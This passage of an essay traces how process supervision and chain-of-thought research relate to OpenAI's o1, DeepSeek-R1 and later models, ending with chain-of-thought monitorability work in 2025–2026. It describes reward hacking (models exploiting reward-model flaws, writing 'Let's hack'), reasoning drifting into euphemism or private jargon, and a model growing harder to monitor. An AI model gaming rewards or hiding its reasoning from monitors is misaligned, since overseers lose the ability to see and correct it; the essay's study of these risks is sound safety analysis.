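The best evidence connecting process supervision to o1 is that some of the same people worked on both. OpenAI names 21 foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research, and four of them (Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever) co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which has ten authors. A fifth co-author, Bowen Baker, is listed lower down as a contributor. OpenAI also credits two researchers from DeepMind's paper, Francis Song as a foundational contributor and Jonathan Uesato as one of those who tested o1 for dangerous capabilities.

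Lightman did the process-supervision work in a group called MathGen. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, published in August 2025, described the group as instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. By its account, the breakthrough, first called Q* and then Strawberry, came in 2023, when OpenAI combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computing time for working through a problem. The process-supervision paper came out the same year.

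But MathGen was not set up as a safety team. In his 2023 talk, Lightman said its central question was how to make language models better at mathematics and reasoning, and he raised alignment near the end, as a possible implication of the results. He traced the work to a 2021 OpenAI paper that trained outcome reward models on grade-school problems, a year before Ought published its argument. So the group had its own reasons to try grading steps. Safety researchers may have made the idea more attractive, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike co-wrote "Let's Verify Step by Step", but OpenAI would very probably have had a team working on mathematical reasoning without them.

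In the o1 researchers' own account, process supervision also plays a smaller part than the list of names suggests. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview recorded soon after the release, Lightman recalled that his colleagues had built "various different bespoke systems" for mathematics, and that a model trained with the o1 method then scored higher than all of them. When the model got stuck, it also went back and tried something else, which he had long waited to see from a language model. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to produce this behaviour, and that it emerged almost by itself once they let the model think for longer. Neither of them mentioned step labels when describing the breakthrough. The process reward model was probably one of the bespoke systems, in which case o1's method beat it. The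 new method may still have used some step grading, as Lightman said it included "a bunch of fixes and changes".

### DeepSeek-R1 and the need for step labels

Four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a developer could reach similar results without process supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, with no other constraint on how it reasoned. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Like o1, it learned to stop and reconsider, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. The finished model, R1, was also trained with example solutions and with reward models for general helpfulness and safety. It scored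 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. Outside well-structured mathematics, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. A model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes by writing steps that score well without being good, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek added that its failure did not prove the approach couldn't work. It also found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers, the only use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

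None of this shows how OpenAI trained o1. With 800,000 step labels and the people who collected them, OpenAI might have made process supervision work where DeepSeek could not. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that training long reasoning with reinforcement learning works, so the four months between o1 and R1 are a poor guide to how long the discovery would have taken without OpenAI. But R1 does show that step labels were not necessary. If process supervision sped up o1, it probably saved OpenAI some time in developing a method that would have worked without it.

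OpenAI's 2023 process supervision project could have saved time on o1 indirectly, even if OpenAI never rewarded o1 for individual steps. Several of o1's main researchers gained practice in training graders and reading thousands of machine-written solutions. OpenAI also gained a large set of labeled mistakes and a way to recruit expert labelers. The learned scoring function that OpenAI used to rank o1's AIME attempts did much the same job as the 2023 reward model, though it may have scored only whole answers. Outsiders also benefited, because OpenAI published the labels and the project's 500 test problems became MATH-500, a standard benchmark that DeepSeek used to test R1.

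These indirect benefits are plausible but very hard to measure, and most would have come from any serious project on mathematical reasoning. Counting them against safety research requires showing that OpenAI chose this project because of the safety argument, and that the same people would have learned less from the alternative.

### The return of graded reasoning

Rewarding final answers works badly for proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Lightman made this point in 2023 when a mathematician asked him about proofs, and he counted it in favour of grading steps. DeepSeek later ran into the same problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often approved bad ones.

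Their solution was to train a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its faults, and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. This score became the main reward for the model writing the proofs. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

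The verifier gives one score for the whole proof, so this is not process supervision in the strict sense. But the score depends on the reasoning, which in a proof is also the product, so the line between process and outcome blurs. The old problem also arose in training the verifier, which could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore supervised the verifier's reasoning as well as its score, by training another grader to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. By the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling had replaced human experts entirely, which removes one of the obstacles that DeepSeek had reported with R1.

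Safety researchers had worried for years about right answers reached by wrong reasoning, but this company took up the problem because it wanted better proofs. This is some evidence that others would have developed ways to grade reasoning anyway, once checking final answers was no longer enough. OpenAI also moved on to proofs. Alexander Wei, who worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, told Scientific American that he was on the MathGen team. Brown told TechCrunch that the model relied on new reinforcement-learning techniques for skills that are hard to verify, but did not explain them.

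### Did the safety community ever agree on it?

Since o1 came out, few people seem to have claimed explicitly that safety work on process supervision caused it. In July 2025, a commenter in a forum discussion of a paper about keeping chains of thought readable for overseers made nearly the opposite complaint. The commenter recalled that a couple of years earlier the safety community had agreed that developers should prefer process-based RL to outcome-based RL, and cited Anthropic's Core Views and the DeepMind and OpenAI papers. Then outcome-based RL turned out to work better, and companies used it. The commenter did not think that preference had been a hard red line, but called it "a line of some kind" and concluded that developers will cross such lines when capabilities depend on it and the danger isn't immediate.

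Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind remembered it differently. He said that many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid process-based RL for safety reasons, because they did not want training to put pressure on the chain of thought. A model rewarded for steps that look good may learn to write them even when they don't reflect its reasoning, leaving its overseers without an honest view of how it reasons. At Google DeepMind, he could think of perhaps five to ten people, out of thousands of employees, who favoured process-based RL for safety. He also doubted that it had been central to Anthropic's thinking. Another participant agreed, recalling that some safety people had tried to hold the line but most had not.

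Shah's account of OpenAI fits what the company wrote about monitoring when it announced o1. If he is right, safety-minded staff may have helped steer o1 away from process supervision and towards the outcome rewards that later worked well for DeepSeek. Safety thinking would then have influenced o1, but not in the way critics had in mind, which makes the charge against safety research harder to state. However, Shah's recollection is not evidence that this influence changed how OpenAI trained the model.

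Shah still favoured process-based RL and did not think the matter was settled. He said he would never have objected to rewarding outcomes on short tasks with checkable answers, which covers most of what DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. He cared about long tasks where a good result is hard to define and an AI has time to do things its overseers don't understand. He and his colleagues had recently tested process-based RL for such cases in a paper called MONA, which he considered the most direct experiment on the safety idea behind process-based RL. He admitted there were already signs that developers would keep rewarding outcomes on these tasks too.

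## Chain-of-thought research and the value of readable reasoning

### Early safety interest in written reasoning

Overseers can grade a chain of thought only if they can read it. Years before language models could reason in text, some alignment researchers wanted AI systems to do so. Christiano sketched such a system in 2015 and described it more explicitly in 2016. A model trained on human feedback would take on harder problems by splitting them into parts and writing out its reasoning, and the results would help train the next model. In 2023 he still thought this was the most plausible path from AI systems weaker than people to trustworthy ones that surpass them.

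In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI (2021) offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a dataset, and another $1 million for whoever could produce it at scale. It wanted transcripts of text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens, with the dungeon master's thoughts recorded at each step. A full transcript would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. A model trained on such transcripts would write its thoughts before each piece of story. Researchers could then change the thoughts to see whether the story changed too, since the thoughts might have nothing to do with how the model produced the story.

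Soares, who wrote the announcement, worried that the training might accelerate AI by making models more capable, for instance at keeping a long story coherent. MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first, and to go public only if the benefit to alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities. It had tried this one privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. MIRI then went public because other people had published related results and the likely boost to capabilities was modest.

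The secrecy probably made little difference. In January 2022 a reader of the announcement posted a link to a new paper, which showed that large models reason step by step and answer better when the prompt includes a few worked examples. This method did not require MIRI's dataset. By then MIRI had accepted one partial transcript of 266 steps, and it closed the project in May 2024. The project probably contributed little to o1.

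A 2022 proposal called externalized reasoning oversight was based on the new prompting results. Researchers would develop tests of whether a model's written reasoning really produces its answer, build models that pass them, and then have automated overseers check the reasoning for deception or power-seeking. Some commenters worried that models required to reason readably would lose out to models without that requirement, the opposite of the concern about acceleration. One also warned that if developers rewarded correct conclusions, the reasoning would drift from ordinary language, because a model gains by packing more information into each token than people do. Critics of o1 made much the same objection two years later.

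### Who discovered chain of thought?

In chain of thought, a model writes out its reasoning in steps, which Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares to a schoolchild's scratch paper. Christiano said the idea appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. Gwern Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* supports this. It lists 4chan posts from that year in which people got GPT-3 to do arithmetic by talking it through with a fictional character, and other examples dated 17 July. Some of the posts come from a thread about AI Dungeon, the kind of game MIRI later chose. Academic papers on the idea followed in 2021 and 2022. Christiano thought the idea had spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the technique did not yet work very well.

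He added that people inside OpenAI had discussed the idea before the company trained GPT-3. This shows that the idea existed early, but it is weaker evidence that safety research was unnecessary, because Christiano worked at OpenAI in those years and had been proposing something similar since 2015. The 4chan posts are better evidence, since they came from people playing a game.

The 4chan posts are evidence only about prompting, though. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could ask it to show its working, but OpenAI had to figure out how to train o1's reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning. Four years passed between the posts and o1, so the training method may have been much less obvious than the prompt.

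### Christiano's case for sharing information

Christiano made his claim about independent discovery in July 2023, as part of an argument for less secrecy. He wanted the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded, to publish more about what language models can and cannot do, including test results and some details of how to build language model agents. The agents he had in mind split a task into steps people can understand and give each step to a language model. Critics feared that such information would attract investment and help developers.

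He guessed that the benefits of publication were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. Companies and governments take precautions against capabilities they know about, and he thought a realistic improvement in their understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. The people pushing AI forward hardest already understood well what models could do, so they would learn less from publication than everybody else would.

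He also worried less about speeding up agents than about speeding up other kinds of AI. Such an agent takes steps that a person would approve of, and the way the steps are arranged adds to what it can do, so the model inside it can be weaker. Still, he only tentatively guessed that improving agents was good on balance, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for the sake of safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher who joined them would add little.

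### One day now for half a day later

Part of his ambivalence came from a calculation about overhang. Suppose companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, although better agents would make AI much more useful. Easy improvements to agents then accumulate, and developers rush to make them all once investors notice. Making one of these improvements today speeds AI up now but leaves fewer to make during the rush, which slows progress in that period.

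Let r be the number of days returned later for each day of speed-up now, and let v be the value of a later day compared with a day now. Then

net value = v × r − 1,

measured in days at their present value. Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and v was 2, which gives zero. He was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 for r, and thought v could be much higher than 2.

| Days returned (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
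|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

So at Christiano's own value for v, the result ranges from losing a whole day to gaining most of one, depending on a number he could only guess. For r to be well above zero, the neglected area must be one that will attract a lot of money later, when there is less work left to fund. Christiano noted that r must average zero over all kinds of progress, because bringing everything forward by a day just brings AGI a day closer. The argument therefore doesn't justify speeding up AI in general. He also expected better agents to draw investment into machine learning as a whole, which is a further drawback.

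The value of v depends on what people do with the time. Christiano expected far more safety research once AI systems became visibly risky, with better systems to study and governments paying attention. Someone who accepts Soares's argument about serial time would set v at 1, at least for research that needs 25 calendar years no matter when those years fall. In the v = 1 column, the trade is a net loss whenever r is below 1.

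### What Christiano and Habryka expected

Habryka agreed that sharing information was probably good, but he thought Christiano was wrong about where agents were heading. AutoGPT, the best-known attempt to have a language model split up its own tasks, did not really work, and Habryka knew of no fair test in which handing sub-problems to separate processes beat a good prompt. He expected developers to instead train models end to end, using reinforcement learning on complicated tasks. He thought this would greatly improve performance but make agents hard to audit, and he counted it among the worst ways for AI to develop.

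Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than RLHF's. Models already did much better when they wrote one sentence after another as a person would, which they had learned by imitating people. He still wanted some reinforcement learning because he doubted that models relying on written reasoning alone could compete, but he preferred process-based RL, which he thought was about as safe as training a model to imitate people.

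Habryka was right about the size of the gain. o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o in mathematics, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero is cleaner evidence because its own score rose about fivefold during reinforcement learning.

Christiano better predicted what the result would look like. He had predicted that the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing would keep growing, and that models trained end to end would still use steps that are at least superficially understandable. Both predictions hold for o1 and R1. Habryka had predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful (less true to how the model reaches its answer) and that reasoning inside the model would eventually replace them. Christiano partly agreed, since he expected written reasoning to become unfaithful on questions of any fixed difficulty as models became strong enough to answer them without it.

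This outcome complicates Christiano's argument that agents are a safer path. He had seen readable reasoning as an alternative to end-to-end training, but it instead made end-to-end training effective, because reinforcement learning has a lot to improve in a model that writes at length.

### Was o1 a step in the wrong direction?

In November 2024 the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that training like o1's threw away two useful properties of earlier models. One was a weak kind of readability. If GPT-4 reasons step by step and gets a better answer, the improvement basically comes from what the steps say, because nobody has trained it to write text that helps in any other way. o1's training rewards any text that leads to better answers, whether it helps through better reasoning or through patterns that only the model can use.

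The other property was that GPT-4 mostly does what it appears to be doing. If someone asks it for a plan to eliminate cancer, it doesn't suggest killing everything that can get cancer. Demski thought its grasp of ordinary human concepts was good enough for useful work but would fail under strong optimisation. Heavier reinforcement learning brings back the problem of having to specify exactly what we want.

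Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that it depends on the alternative. He ranked four designs from safest to most dangerous:

1. A pretrained model with a little RLHF, and a lot of surrounding software that organises its work.
2. A model trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful.
3. The same without those measures, so that the chain of thought turns into a private jargon.
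4. A model that reasons internally and does not have to pass its thoughts through text at all.

He expected the ranking by capability to be exactly the reverse, and predicted that companies would work their way down the list while telling themselves it was fine. He hoped that enough research on faithfulness might let them stay at the second design for some time, possibly until AGI. A faithful chain of thought would let developers see when they had failed to give an AI good goals, though it would not itself make those goals good.

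Some commenters were more hopeful. One argued that an AI rewarded very rarely, say once at the end of a year-long project, has great freedom in how it works, but is so slow to train that developers will prefer more frequent feedback. Demski had a less extreme case in mind, in which o1 was a move from RLHF, where people judge every answer, towards chess-style training, where only winning counts. Another commenter pointed out that o1 uses its knowledge of human writing to decide what to try next, so it can't easily give up ordinary language, and that even a new language for mathematics might be quite readable. Someone replied with the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's supposed proof of the abc conjecture, which is written in a sort of mathematical English but is still hard to understand.

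A similar split appeared under *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, which argued that nobody can trust a chain of thought once training rewards the results it leads to. A commenter called chain-of-thought reasoning "a marked improvement" for alignment, because it gets more out of the same underlying model and so moves work from the model's opaque internals into text. The two sides were making different comparisons. o1's reasoning may well be less trustworthy than GPT-4's, but GPT-4 could not do what o1 does. A model that matched o1 without long written reasoning would have to do more of its thinking where nobody can read it.

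*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, made the hopeful case in more detail. It argued that safety would benefit from easier oversight and from the high cost of running these models. OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on one benchmark, so the first AGI might be too expensive to run in millions of copies. Branwen replied that such a model might mainly be used to produce training data for a cheaper one, in which case the high cost wouldn't last.

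The author had also assumed in the post that reinforcement learning on a chain of thought is process supervision. Kokotajlo objected that much of it rewards outcomes. He also argued that rewarding both process and outcomes is worse than rewarding outcomes alone, because a model whose reasoning has to look nice learns to use euphemisms. The author accepted this and added a note that more of this training would be bad for safety.

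### The case for monitoring

The main benefit claimed for reasoning models is that an overseer can read their plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) made this case. Monitorability is how far a model's chain of thought lets an overseer notice that the model intends to misbehave. The paper's co-authors included Hendrycks, Kokotajlo and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

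The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning rests partly on how the models work. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A later layer can send its result back to an earlier one only through a written token, which the model then reads from the first layer up. Any long enough sequence of reasoning steps must therefore go through the text. On hard tasks the model needs to write out its reasoning, and on easier ones it often does so anyway. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward. If the most dangerous acts need long planning, a monitor that reads the text has a chance of catching them.

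Training teaches an ordinary model to make all its output look helpful and harmless, including the reasoning it writes in response to a prompt. If a developer rewards a reasoning model only for its final answer, training doesn't directly encourage reasoning that looks good, so the reasoning can reveal things that are hidden in the answer.

Demski had objected to the same feature of the training. The two views are compatible, because reasoning can be faithful without being readable. A commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* explained that rewarding outcomes encourages a model to actually use what it writes, but also to find strategies that its overseers might not recognise.

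Korbak and colleagues thought monitorability could easily disappear. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift from English, and new architectures might let models reason without writing. Training against a monitor can also make the reasoning less informative. They wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They treated process supervision, which safety researchers had promoted a few years earlier, mainly as a threat, but accepted that a large gain in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability.

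If monitoring works, only part of the credit belongs to safety research. Models write out their reasoning because it makes them better at hard tasks, and companies would have trained them to do it even if they had no interest in oversight. Safety researchers proposed reading the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, worked out how to test whether it can be trusted, and argued against training models to make it look good. That work has clear value for safety and probably little effect on capabilities, so it is close to what Hendrycks asked for in 2022.

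### Monitorability in 2026

Developers took up some of this advice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests in December 2025. OpenAI later released data and code for the tests, along with results for earlier models, including o1. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that AI companies publish such results and, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". In March OpenAI found that its models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made monitoring more trustworthy. It did not know why the models had so little control, or whether this would last.

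It lasted about six months, until OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the company calling the drop "substantial". According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary from the same month, Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing anything down and has more control over what it does write. This is roughly what Habryka predicted in 2023.

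OpenAI attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than to pressure on the chain of thought or a change of architecture. Astra does use a small amount of recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more internal reasoning before it writes each token. This brings it slightly closer to Kokotajlo's fourth design, although it still writes a chain of thought and needs it for hard problems. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* doubted OpenAI's explanation because the decline was larger than the earlier trend would suggest. It added that the explanation would be worse news if true, since a company can more easily reverse a bad training decision than stop making models smarter.

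Tomek Korbak said of OpenAI's model Astra that monitors which see its actions as well as its reasoning still work reliably. OpenAI has also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires it to write down. Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the decline and for substitutes, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly, but says it is unsure whether they will work.
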